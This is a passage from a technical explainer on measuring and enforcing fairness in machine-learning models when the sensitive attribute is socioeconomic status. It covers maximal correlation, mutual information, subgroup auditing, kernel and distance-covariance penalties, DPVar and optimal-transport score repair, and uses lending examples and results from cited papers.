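| | HGR | 0.732 | 0.356 | 0.371 | 0.395 |
| | Binned disparity | 0.353 | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.136 |

The HGR rows use Grari and colleagues' own estimator, which favours their method. As a check, they added the binned disparity, GDP computed with 50 equal bins. They wrote that their method did best on this measure on all three datasets, but the mutual-information penalty had a lower disparity on the motor data. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

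All three penalties clearly reduced dependence, and the two networks did at least slightly better than Mary's penalty in most comparisons. On the motor and Communities data, however, the HGR differences between the penalties were smaller than the variation between runs. Reducing dependence also roughly doubled the squared error on two of the three datasets. The binned disparity compares only averages, so it can't show whether the spread of predictions became more equal.

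Grari and colleagues also tested a less demanding criterion, *equalized residuals*, which requires the model's errors to be independent of the attribute. If young drivers make more claims, demographic parity requires the same average price at every age, so older drivers generally pay more than they cost. Equalized residuals allows young drivers to pay more, as long as the model's errors are distributed the same way at every age. On the census data, this criterion raised squared error from 0.274 to only 0.334. In the 2019 version, Grari and colleagues also compared penalties on invented insurance data. Halving the HGR of the errors, from 0.61 to about 0.30, raised squared error by 67% with the two networks and by 98% with Mary's penalty.

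### Mutual information and adversaries

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it too is zero only under independence. For two variables with a few categories each, it is

I(U; V) = sum of P(u, v) × log[P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))].

For the lender with approval rates of 35% and 65%, mutual information is 0.046 (with natural logarithms), almost exactly half of χ². Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite a theorem that mutual information approaches half the sum of the squared singular values, excluding the first, as dependence weakens. Near independence, mutual information and χ² therefore add up all the ways a score depends on SES, while HGR measures only the strongest. This is why Lee and colleagues penalize several singular values.

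Mutual information is also hard to estimate for a continuous attribute. *FairReweighing* (2025) estimates it for equalized odds by measuring how much better the true outcome and the prediction together indicate a person's attribute than the outcome alone does. It uses linear regressions, which make the calculation easy but lose much of the benefit of using mutual information. In the opening example, a linear regression of SES on the score is flat, so the method would find no dependence.

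A standard adversary, which predicts SES from the model's output, can miss dependence too. If it is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average SES of people with that output. For the lender that favours applicants in the middle, that average is the 50th percentile among both approved and rejected applicants, so knowing the decision doesn't improve the adversary's prediction. Grari and colleagues' second network would detect this pattern, because it can transform SES into distance from the median. Lee and colleagues add that training an adversary can fail to converge.

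### Perfect correlation in independent data

HGR is defined for a whole population, and applying the definition directly to a sample gives an uninformative value. Suppose four applicants have incomes of $21,300, $34,750, $48,213 and $90,100, and scores of 62, 41, 55 and 47. A lookup table can turn each income into that applicant's score, which makes the correlation between the score and the transformed income exactly 1. This works for any number of applicants with distinct incomes, even if the scores are random. A penalty based on this value would be the same for almost every model, so it couldn't guide training.

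Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) point out in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* that any method flexible enough to pass through every data point has this problem. Practical estimators therefore have to restrict the transformations they allow. Suppose 2,000 applicants have scores unrelated to their SES, and an analyst fits a polynomial in SES to the scores. A polynomial of degree 5 typically reaches a correlation of about 0.05 by chance. At degree 100 the correlation is about 0.22, and at degree 1,999 it is 1.

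Restricting the transformations weakens HGR's guarantee, because an estimate of zero then shows only that none of the permitted transformations reveals any dependence. The lender that repaired its two halves has a true HGR of 0.17, because its approval rate drops sharply at the median. Polynomials approximate such a drop poorly, so the estimated correlation is only 0.09 at degree 1, 0.13 at degree 3 and 0.15 at degree 5.

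Grari and colleagues tested their networks on samples of 500 pairs with strong curved relationships. The networks always gave the highest estimate of the methods compared. Grari and colleagues took this estimate as the closest to the truth because the correlation found with a restricted set of functions can't exceed the true maximum. That is correct for a population, but a sample estimate can exceed the true value by fitting noise. Giuliani and Lombardi found that this happened with points scattered around a circle. The neural estimate was too high, and the transformations worked poorly on new points from the same distribution. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the transformations on one half of the data and computing the correlation on the other.

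### Disagreement between estimators

The choice of estimator can change the result considerably. Grari and colleagues measured their fair models with their own neural networks, the kernel method, and a third estimator that tries random wave-shaped transformations. On the census data, the three gave 0.057, 0.046 and 0.042. On Communities and Crime, where the test data contained only about 400 communities, they gave 0.356, 0.097 and 0.171 for the same model. If a regulator set a limit of 0.2, that model would fail under the first estimator and pass under the other two.

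The kernel estimate also depends on its bandwidth and on the grid used to compute the integral. Giuliani and Lombardi found that it often underestimated the true value. A neural estimate depends on the size of the networks and their random starting point. When Giuliani and Lombardi ran it with 30 different random seeds on the same data, the results fluctuated strongly.

Another problem with the upper bound is that a model with a lower χ² doesn't always have a lower HGR. Suppose one model has one nonzero singular value after the first, equal to 0.30, and another has ten, each equal to 0.10. The first model has the lower χ², at 0.09 compared with 0.10, but its HGR is three times as high.

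On the census data in the 2019 version of Grari and colleagues' paper, a model trained to minimize χ² had a slightly lower χ² than the model trained on HGR (0.004 compared with 0.005 by the kernel estimate), but a higher HGR (0.069 compared with 0.057). These differences are small. More worrying, χ² should be at least as large as HGR², but the first model's estimated χ² of 0.004 is below its estimated HGR² of about 0.0048. At this level of fairness, estimation error is larger than the differences between the models.

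### What the coefficient leaves out

Like ordinary correlation, maximal correlation (HGR) ignores the size of a disparity. It is 1 both for the bank whose credit limits rise with status by $8,000 and for the bank whose limits rise by $800. HGR therefore needs to be paired with a measure in the units of the outcome, such as GDP or GeDI.

Another advantage of HGR for SES is that, unlike second-order GeDI, it doesn't depend on the scale of measurement. Its value is the same whether the analyst records income in dollars, as a logarithm or as a percentile, since f and g can convert between these scales.

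Shilova and colleagues object that HGR measures overall dependence without showing who is worse off. The lender that favours the rich and the lender that favours the middle both have an HGR of 0.35. Plotting the transformations can help show who is worse off, but the kernel method doesn't produce them explicitly.

### Polynomial transformations

Giuliani and Lombardi address several of these problems by allowing only polynomials of a degree that the analyst chooses. The estimate is the same on every run, and the analyst can plot both transformations and read their coefficients. Raising the degree never lowers the estimate, so the analyst can see when extra flexibility stops making much difference to it. On three fairness datasets, that happened at about degree 3.

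A faster version transforms only one variable at a time and keeps the higher of the two results. It fails on the circle, where neither variable is a function of the other. It would detect the unequal spread in the opening example, because the squared distance of each score from 50 has a correlation of 0.35 with SES.

This restriction led the method, with degree 5, to underestimate a rapidly oscillating relationship. It also makes the results depend on whether the analyst enters income in dollars or as a logarithm, because a polynomial in one is not a polynomial in the other. Changing the unit or starting point of the scale does not affect the results.

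Giuliani and Lombardi trained neural networks with a penalty that applies only when HGR exceeds a limit. The table shows results on validation data. For the first two datasets, performance is the share of variation explained. For Adult, it is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Data, attribute and limit | Performance without limit | Performance, polynomial | Performance, neural | HGR, polynomial | HGR, neural |
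|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census tracts, income, 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Communities, percentage white, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Adult, age, 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The two methods reduce performance by about the same amount. Each HGR figure comes from the estimator used in training, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. On the Communities data, both methods kept HGR within the limit in training, at 0.28 and 0.30. On validation data, it rose by 0.09 with polynomials and 0.16 with neural networks, which fits the concern about overfitting.

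The first row is the closest to SES because its sensitive attribute is income. The model in that row lost more than two thirds of its predictive performance, but it was predicting child poverty, which depends on family income almost by definition. A lender's model for predicting default might lose much less. The rows also describe census tracts rather than people.

### A comparison of penalties in 2025

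In December 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared several dependence penalties on Adult, using the same neural network for each. They included distance covariance, which compares the distances between people's predictions with the distances between their attributes. Their own penalty uses the *Cauchy-Schwarz divergence*, which measures how little two groups' score distributions overlap. The gaps between men and women are in percentage points:

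| Penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Maximal correlation reduced accuracy the most, and its accuracy varied the most between runs. Liu and colleagues blame the neural estimator, which makes training noisy and sensitive to its settings. Adversarial debiasing did worse in a separate test, where its demographic parity gap was 16.3 points, about the same as with no penalty.

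The table shows only one setting of each penalty, so we can't tell from it which would be most accurate at the same level of fairness. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also depends on a bandwidth. When Liu and colleagues varied it, the demographic parity gap ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points. The two narrowest bandwidths gave the smallest gaps, but accuracy fell to 25%, the same as predicting a high income for everyone.

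The main limitation for socioeconomic status is that the test used a sensitive attribute with only two values. Any function of such an attribute just relabels the two groups, so the test didn't have to search for a transformation of the attribute. Income would require that search, which creates the risk of finding a perfect correlation in independent data.

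## What changes when the attribute has several dimensions?

The measures discussed so far track how predictions change along a single scale. To apply them to SES, a lender must either combine the components into an index, whose weights are disputable, or test each component separately. A third option is to treat income, education and the other components as one vector and require *joint fairness*, meaning fairness with respect to all of them together. This is the most demanding option, and it rules out most methods that rely on counting people.

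### The counting problem

Suppose a lender records five components (income, education, occupation, wealth and parental background) and divides each into five bands. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, or cells, so 10,000 applicants give an average of 3.2 per cell. In a cell of three people, the approval rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A margin of error of about 7 percentage points requires about 200 applicants in each cell, or 625,000 in all.

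Even a fair lender would appear unfair in such a table. If it approved each applicant with 50% probability, and applicants fell into the cells at random, about 500 cells would contain applicants but no approvals. Real applicants would be spread less evenly, with some cells crowded and many empty, because rich people tend to be well educated and to have well-educated parents.

Using two bands per component leaves only 32 cells of about 312 people each, but then the lender can't see differences within each band. Each additional component doubles the number of cells.

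### When separate checks all pass

Testing one component at a time avoids the small cells, but it can miss a disparity completely. Suppose applicants' income and education ranks are independent, and a lender approves people who are above the median on both or below it on both:

| | Education below median | Education above median | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below median | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Income above median | 0% | 100% | 50% |
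| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose applicants at every income level have a 50% approval rate, and so do applicants at every education level. Generalized demographic parity (GDP), GeDI and maximal correlation are then all zero when measured for income and education separately. Yet income and education together determine the outcome. For example, an applicant with above-median income and education gets a loan, while one with above-median income but below-median education does not.

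A linear measure that includes both ranks still has an R², the share of variance explained, of zero. Adding the product of the two ranks, each measured from its median, raises R² to 56%.

The rule is artificial, but a model might produce a milder version if it treated unusual combinations, such as a high income with little education, as a sign of fraud. Checking income and education separately would probably catch part of that pattern in real data. Because the two are correlated, their ranks match more often at the extremes of income than near the median, so approval would vary with income.

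The same thing can happen with more components. Suppose a lender approves applicants who are above the median on zero, two or four of five independent components. An auditor who tested every combination of up to four components would find a 50% approval rate in every group, even though all five components together determine the decision.

*INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states that predictions independent of a whole vector of attributes are also independent of every subset of its components. A lender that achieves joint fairness on five components therefore doesn't need to retrain its model if a regulator later asks about only two of them.

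### Fairness gerrymandering

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour one party. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, by Michael Kearns and three co-authors, uses the word for models that look fair on each predefined group but treat some combination of groups badly, whether or not anyone intended it. In the paper's example, a model accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half the people of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women.

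A US court faced a similar problem in DeGraffenreid v General Motors, an example from *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024). Five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against them. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate. This worry is much greater for SES, because dividing each of five components into five bands creates 3,125 classes.

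Kearns and colleagues avoid listing the classes. They choose a family of groups, which can be infinite, and limit the disparity for every group in it. If a group contains a share α of the population, and its approval rate differs from the overall rate by β, then the model must satisfy

α × β ≤ γ

for every group in the family, where γ is the tolerance. They define a similar condition for false positives, which in lending are approvals of people who would default.

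One useful family of groups is defined by weighted sums of the sensitive attributes. Each group contains everyone whose sum falls on one side of a cut-off, and because the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many such groups. In the two-component example, one group is the applicants whose income and education ranks, written from 0 to 1, add up to less than 2/3. They make up 22% of applicants and have an approval rate of 87.5%, so their weighted disparity is 0.222 × 0.375, or about 0.083. A lender with a tolerance of 0.05 would fail.

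Multiplying by α, the group's share of applicants, keeps small samples from dominating the result. With 10,000 applicants and a fair lender, the standard error of the weighted disparity for any one group is at most 0.0025. As with GDP, though, the lender can treat a small group very badly and still have a low weighted disparity. Rejecting everyone in the poorest 1% while approving half of all applicants gives a weighted disparity of only 0.005. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, object that the smallest communities are often the most marginalized.

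The family of groups can't include every possible group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the family's *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexibly its members can divide a dataset. The data an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Groups defined by weighted sums of five attributes form an infinite family with a VC dimension of six, so auditing them can take far less data than auditing a table of 3,125 cells.

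### Why the audit is hard

An auditor with enough data may still be unable to find the worst-treated group. Looking for it amounts to predicting the lender's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If the lender approves half of all applicants and some group has a weighted disparity of γ, an auditor who guesses one outcome for its members and the other for everyone else can be right with probability 0.5 + 2γ, which is 67% for the group in the example. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with unequal treatment.

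Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is computationally equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, the task of finding a rule that beats chance whenever the chosen family contains one. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always complete either task in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes or the weighted sums above.

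No set of four components helps predict the decisions of the lender that counts components above the median, so an auditor who adds one component at a time can't tell whether the search is making progress. The auditor could check every combination of five components, but not of fifty.

Auditing can be hard even when the data are not the least favourable possible. Under an assumption borrowed from cryptography, Hsu and colleagues found that auditing groups defined by weighted sums of the attributes is still hard when the attributes follow a normal distribution. This holds even if the auditor only has to say whether a badly treated group exists, without identifying it.

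There is an efficient approximate method for groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Each of these groups contains exactly half the population, so the method is poorly suited to SES, where the concern is often the poorest tenth. It would also miss the disparity in the two-component example, because any straight line through the point where both ranks are at the median leaves a 50% approval rate on each side.

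In practice, Kearns and colleagues search for unfairly treated groups with ordinary regression, which is fast but not guaranteed to find them. In the two-component example, a linear regression of decisions on the two ranks is flat, so an auditor relying on it would find nothing. Such an audit can prove that a model is unfair by finding an unfairly treated group, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the model is fair.

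The same search can be used in training. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which chooses a model with few errors, and an auditor, which looks for the group with the largest violation. The learner adjusts to the violations found so far, and the process repeats. The result is a set of models from which one is drawn at random, rather than a single model. On the Communities and Crime data, this method roughly equalized false positive rates across all groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, and the predictions remained useful.

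### Similarity between applicants

Another approach is to measure the dependence between predictions and the whole vector, without looking for groups. Kang and colleagues penalize the mutual information between the two. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*, propose FairCOCCO, which relies on a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two people are. Theirs is

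similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²),

where the distance is between two applicants' vectors of sensitive attributes and σ is the median distance in the data. Two identical applicants have a similarity of 1. At the median distance it is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01.

The method makes one table of similarities between all pairs of applicants and another of similarities between their predictions. It centres and rescales both tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. Dividing this sum by the overall size of each table gives a score between 0 and 1, much like a correlation between the tables. The score is high when applicants with similar SES tend to get similar predictions. With enough data, it approaches zero only if predictions are independent of the whole SES vector.

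This avoids cells because it combines any number of components into a single distance. But the distance depends on the units. If one applicant earns $20,000 more than another and has ten more years of schooling, the income difference determines almost all of the distance. Analysts usually rescale each component first, which amounts to choosing weights. The weights matter less here than in an index because they don't change what a true score of zero means, but they do affect which disparities analysts can detect in a limited sample.

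Liu and colleagues used the score as a penalty, with equalized odds as the fairness criterion. They compared it with two existing penalties, one based on maximal correlation and the other on mutual information. They applied these two to each attribute separately.

| Data and sensitive attributes | Measure | No penalty | Separate, maximal correlation | Separate, mutual information | FairCOCCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
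| Credit Card: sex, education, marital status | Accuracy | 82% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| | Joint score | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| KDD-Census: age, sex, race | Accuracy | 95% | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| | Joint score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Communities and Crime: racial make-up | Squared error | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Joint score | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

On the Credit Card data, where the task is to predict default, the joint score fell from 0.13 to 0.01 and accuracy fell by one percentage point. The small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model still predicts well, because about 78% of the borrowers did not default, and a model that predicted no defaults would be 78% accurate. On KDD-Census, about 94% of people are below the income threshold, so a model that put everyone below it could match FairCOCCO's accuracy.

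The loss of accuracy was much larger on Communities and Crime. Squared error nearly tripled, while the joint score fell by only about 60%. Crime rates are strongly related to racial make-up in these data, so removing the dependence removes much of what the model uses to predict. Demographic parity increased the error somewhat less, to 0.49, and lowered the joint score from 0.20 to 0.08. On a small dataset of 649 students, the penalty barely reduced the joint score, from 0.16 to 0.14.

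FairCOCCO had the lowest joint score on all three datasets in the table, which is expected because the comparison uses FairCOCCO's own score. More interestingly, it also did at least as well on most individual attributes. Separate penalties compete during training, and Liu and colleagues found that they often improved fairness for one attribute while worsening it for another.

The main drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of applicants in the exact version. Liu and colleagues reduce it by using approximations and computing the penalty on small batches. In their tests, the score became stable with batches of more than 256 people.

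### Distance covariance

*Distance covariance* uses distances directly instead of converting them to similarities. For every pair of applicants, it computes the distance between their predictions and the distance between their attribute vectors, which gives two tables of distances. It then centres both tables, multiplies matching entries and averages the products. The result is zero only if predictions and attributes are independent.

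A simplified version of the two-component lender has four equally common types of applicant, with income and education each either 0 (low) or 1 (high). The squared distance covariance between the decision and either component alone is zero, but between the decision and the pair it is 0.073. The measure detects the dependence on the pair because applicants who differ on one component are 1 apart and get different decisions, while those who differ on both are √2 (about 1.41) apart and get the same decision. If the analyst instead added the two differences, the larger distance would be 2 and the covariance for the pair would also be zero.

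Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, tested two ways of using distance covariance for several attributes. They introduced one of these, *concatenated distance covariance*, which joins the attributes into one vector, as in the example above. They proved that it equals the sum of the separate distance covariances plus a joint term. In the four-type example, the joint term accounts for the whole 0.073.

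*Joint distance covariance*, an older measure, covers every dependence among the variables, including dependence among the attributes. This is a problem for SES because no change to a lender's model can make its applicants' income independent of their education, so the penalty can never reach zero. Some of the remaining terms also involve the predictions and can make training unstable when the penalty is heavy.

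Lee and colleagues compared the two on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, where the task is to predict reoffending. The sensitive attributes were sex, ethnicity and age. The table shows prediction error and the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between subgroups. The researchers kept age continuous in training but cut it into three bins to calculate the divergence.

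| Penalty weight | Error, concatenated | Divergence, concatenated | Error, joint | Divergence, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 0.2152 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.050 | 0.2199 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 0.2215 | 0.0237 | 0.2242 | 0.0191 |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.0212 | 0.2265 | 0.0196 |

Both penalties removed most of the divergence with a small increase in error. As expected, joint distance covariance could not reach zero. It started at 0.024 and never fell below 0.006, and beyond a weight of 40 the divergence began to rise slightly. The concatenated version kept improving. But when Lee and colleagues chose moderate weights that gave the two versions nearly the same divergence, the joint version had the lower error. The concatenated version still seems safer for SES, whose components are strongly related.

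Computing time grows with the square of the number of applicants. For 10,000 applicants that means 100 million pairs, whereas a method whose time grows with the cube needs on the order of a trillion steps.

### One score from several attributes

Giuliani and Lombardi extend GeDI to several attributes by training a neural network to combine them into one number. If A is the vector of attributes, f the network and Ŷ the prediction, then the measure is the largest value over all f of

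cov(f(A), Ŷ) / σ(f(A)),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. In effect, the network builds an SES index, but picks the weights and curves that make the lender look most unfair. For the two-component lender, it would learn to give a high number to applicants whose ranks match and a low one to the rest, and the measure would be 0.5. If a network sees only income, or only education, the measure is zero.

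Unlike second-order GeDI, this version also gives a value that doesn't depend on the unit or starting point of the scale, because a flexible network can undo any change of scale. Giuliani and Lombardi state that the new measure equals the ordinary gap when there are two groups, but their formula gives half the gap for groups of equal size. This doesn't affect their experiments, because they report each result as a percentage of the value in the original data.

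They trained models to keep unfairness within 20% of its original level, measured either jointly across the attributes or for each attribute separately. The table shows results on validation data. Lower loss means better predictions.

| Data and sensitive attributes | Joint unfairness, joint limit | Joint unfairness, separate limits | Loss, joint limit | Loss, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
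| Student Performance: sex, school, address, age | 65% | 90% | 2.60 | 2.91 |
| COMPAS: sex, race | 23% | 34% | 61.96 | 61.83 |
| Law School: sex, race, family income | 22% | 35% | 15.89 | 15.89 |
| Adult: sex, race, age | 25% | 38% | 12.23 | 12.05 |

Law School is the most relevant dataset here because it includes family income as a continuous attribute. The joint limit left 22% of the joint unfairness in place, compared with 35% under the separate limits, and the loss was the same. The joint version was also about four times as fast, because the separate version has to train one network for each attribute.

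In the Student Performance dataset, the joint limit reduced unfairness to 11% on the training data but only to 65% on the validation data. The sample was small, with 649 students for four attributes, so the network had probably learned patterns that did not carry over to other students.

Giuliani and Lombardi also compared their measure with two that list every subgroup, including the weighted disparity of Kearns and colleagues. They had to leave out age and income because the other two measures require categories. On COMPAS, limiting the weighted disparity left 37% of the joint GeDI, while limiting GeDI left only 20% of the weighted disparity, and the loss was almost the same in both cases. On Law School, limiting GeDI reduced all three measures the most but also gave the highest loss, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter limit rather than a better measure.

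The argument for the network is that it can learn about a small group from similar, larger ones. That helps when the lender treats similar people similarly. But if the lender treats one small group much worse than similar groups, the network may smooth away the difference.

### DPVar

Petrulionyte and colleagues take a more direct route to mean demographic parity. Their measure, DPVar, published in July 2026, is the variance of the conditional mean, m:

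DPVar = Var(m(A)).

GDP averages the distance between m(A) and the overall mean, and DPVar averages the square of that distance. For the lender whose approval rate rises from 20% to 80% with status, DPVar is 0.03. For the two-component lender, it is 0 when computed on either component alone and 0.25 when computed on both together.

DPVar is also related to the new version of GeDI, and would equal its square if both were estimated perfectly. Giuliani and Lombardi maximize a ratio that is largest when the network reproduces the conditional mean, and the maximum is the standard deviation of that mean. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they estimate the variation in the conditional mean.

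Petrulionyte and colleagues estimate the conditional mean by training a second neural network, h, to predict the outputs of the lender's model from the sensitive attributes, A. This regression works because the conditional mean is the function of A that predicts those outputs with the smallest squared error. The network learns from all applicants at once, without dividing them into cells, so data from applicants with similar profiles informs each estimate.

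The difficulty is that the conditional mean changes whenever the lender's model changes. Training has to alternate between updating h on one part of the data and improving the model. For the second step, the computer needs the gradient, which shows how a small change to the model affects the objective. If f(X) is the prediction, Y the true outcome, μ the average prediction, α the weight of the penalty and ∂f the change in the prediction when the model's parameters change, the gradient is

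2E((f(X) − Y) ∂f) + 2αE((h(A) − μ) ∂f).

The first term reduces prediction error. The second lowers predictions for people whose profile has a mean score above the overall average and raises them for people whose profile has a mean score below it. If the overall average is 0.5 and applicants with Ana's profile average 0.7, the penalty pushes their scores down in proportion to the difference of 0.2.

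The formula takes little compute because it contains no derivative of h. The derivative of the variance is 2E((h − μ) ∂h). Because h at each profile is the average of the predictions there, ∂h is the average of ∂f at that profile, and replacing ∂h with ∂f doesn't change the result. Petrulionyte and colleagues call the method that uses this formula FBO. A slower alternative, ITD, trains h for a few more steps and differentiates through them.

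### Testing DPVar

A controlled test used simulated data for which the correct answer was known. The data had a three-dimensional sensitive attribute and two inputs. The average of the first input followed the wave described earlier, while the second input had the same average at every profile but a varying spread. A method aimed at equal averages should reduce the weight on the first input and leave the weight on the second unchanged. With a penalty weight of 1, for example, the best linear model's weight on the first input falls from 0.98 to 0.49, and its weight on the second stays at 2.

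FBO came close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range. ITD moved in the right direction but covered less of the range. Adversarial debiasing, an adapted version of GDP, and penalties based on linear dependence did not follow the best trade-off.

In a broader benchmark, Petrulionyte and colleagues used 21 public regression datasets, which they selected from 105 by fixed rules before training any fair model. In each dataset, they treated 3 to 20 numerical columns as sensitive. These columns had no social meaning. The researchers chose them because they helped predict the outcome and shared some information with other columns, so deleting them would not remove all of that information. For each of three limits on DPVar, the winner was the method with the lowest error among those that met the limit on validation data.

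ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the strictest and loosest limits, and the adapted GDP narrowly beat it at the middle one. Both DPVar methods used fewer outcome labels than the other methods because they set aside part of the data for the second regression. However, the limits were on DPVar, which the other methods were not designed to reduce. The benchmark also left out FairCOCCO, concatenated distance covariance and the new GeDI, so a lender can't use it to choose the best joint method.

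The final test used ten continuous attributes of communities in the Communities and Crime dataset: four percentages for race and ethnicity, four for age, the share of residents who were foreign-born, and the share who spoke little English. The original GDP estimator computes the conditional mean on a grid with 18 points along each attribute, so two attributes require 324 points and ten require 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. Storing the grid coordinates for a batch of 200 communities would take about 28.6 petabytes, so Petrulionyte and colleagues compressed the ten attributes into two before applying GDP. The two compressed attributes kept 64% of the variance of the original ten.

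FBO, ITD and a simple penalty on linear dependence were among the best methods over most of the range. The linear penalty trained in under a second, compared with 9 seconds for FBO and 47 for ITD. The disparities in these data may be mostly linear, in which case a flexible method would improve little on the linear penalty.

When methods were scored on both error and DPVar, with DPVar weighted twice as heavily, FBO beat the compressed GDP on all five random splits of the data. With DPVar weighted ten times as heavily, FBO's advantage was small enough to be due to chance, and ITD did clearly worse than GDP. The five splits reuse the same 1,994 communities, so they are weaker evidence than five separate datasets would be.

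### Equal averages in many dimensions

DPVar does not control the spread or shape of predictions. In the controlled test, FBO by design kept using the input whose spread varied with the sensitive attribute. A lender might not want that, because scores that vary more among the rich can lead to very unequal approval rates even when the averages match. FairCOCCO and distance covariance are designed to detect differences in spread. DPVar also does not measure equalized odds or whether two similar individuals get similar predictions.

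Its accuracy also depends on the second regression. If h is too simple, it misses part of the conditional mean, and the lender looks fairer than it is. For example, a linear h would give the two-component lender a DPVar of zero. If h is too flexible, DPVar can indicate unfairness that isn't there, so Petrulionyte and colleagues fit h on one part of the test data and measure DPVar on another. On Communities and Crime, using a different kind of model for h gave almost the same values (correlation 0.999). But two models that share information between similar profiles can both miss a small group with an unusual profile, and the number of possible profiles grows with every component the lender adds.

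## Can the standard repairs for two groups be carried over?

Fairness penalties carry over to a continuous attribute once a measure such as generalized demographic parity replaces the gap between two groups. The other standard repairs depend on groups more directly. A lender using group-specific cut-offs must know each applicant's group, reweighting starts with counting the members of each group, and a hiring quota reserves places for a group.

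### Changing finished scores

Group-specific cut-offs apply to only one yes-or-no decision. If the lender also uses scores to set interest rates, it needs repaired scores with the same distribution in every group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues showed how to produce these scores in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible.

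They explain the repair with salaries. Suppose 30% of candidates belong to a minority group, and one of them would earn $40,000 at current market rates, more than 80% of that group. A majority candidate with the same rank in their own group would earn $50,000. The repair pays both candidates the average of the two salaries, weighted by the size of the groups:

0.3 × $40,000 + 0.7 × $50,000 = $47,000.

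The employer's bill for the two rises from $90,000 to $94,000. (The dollar figures are invented.) In general, if r is a person's rank within their own group, Qₖ(r) is the score at that rank in group k, and pₖ is that group's share of the population, then

repaired score = p₁Q₁(r) + p₂Q₂(r) + …

Chzhen and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible prediction, no score that satisfies full demographic parity has a lower mean squared error than the repaired score. The proof covers any finite number of groups and assumes that scores within a group vary continuously.

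When the attribute is SES, a person's peers are the people at the same SES percentile, u, and the sum becomes an average over all percentiles. Suppose a lender's scores at percentile u follow a normal distribution with mean 550 + 200u and standard deviation 50. Averaging the scores at each rank across percentiles gives a common distribution with mean 650 and standard deviation 50.

| SES percentile | Original score | Average among peers | Rank among peers | Repaired score |
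|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 600 | 570 | 73rd percentile | 680 |
| 50th | 650 | 650 | 50th percentile | 650 |
| 90th | 700 | 730 | 27th percentile | 620 |

The applicant with 600 is 0.6 standard deviations above their peers' average, so the repaired score is 650 + 0.6 × 50 = 680. The applicant with 700 is 0.6 standard deviations below theirs and ends up with 620. With a cut-off of 650, the lender originally approved 2% of the very poorest applicants and 98% of the very richest. It now approves half at every level, as if it had kept the original scores and raised the cut-off smoothly from 550 for the very poorest to 750 for the very richest.

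This avoids the worst results of the two-bin repair, since there is no sudden jump at the median and applicants with the same status keep their order. But the changes to scores are large, with a root mean square of 58 points, which is more than the standard deviation among peers.

The repair also corrects differences in spread. The earlier scores average 50 at every level of wealth, but their standard deviation is 5 among the poorest applicants and 20 among the richest. The common standard deviation is 12.5, so a poor applicant with 60 moves up to 75 and a rich one with 60 moves down to about 56. The repair also widens a five-point gap between two of the poorest applicants to 12.5 points. If their scores were bunched together because the model knew little about them, the difference it magnifies may be mostly noise.

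### Finding a person's peers

The lender needs the distribution of scores at every SES value to compute an applicant's rank among peers. Chzhen and colleagues estimate the distribution in each group from a sample of its members. They add a tiny random number to every score to break ties, then use half of the sample to compute ranks and the other half to look up the score at each rank. This step doesn't require the true outcomes, which suits lenders because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

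Their fairness guarantee holds for any original model, but it depends on the size of the groups. For any two groups, consider the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of people at or below the cut-off. On average, this difference is at most

6 / √(n + 1),

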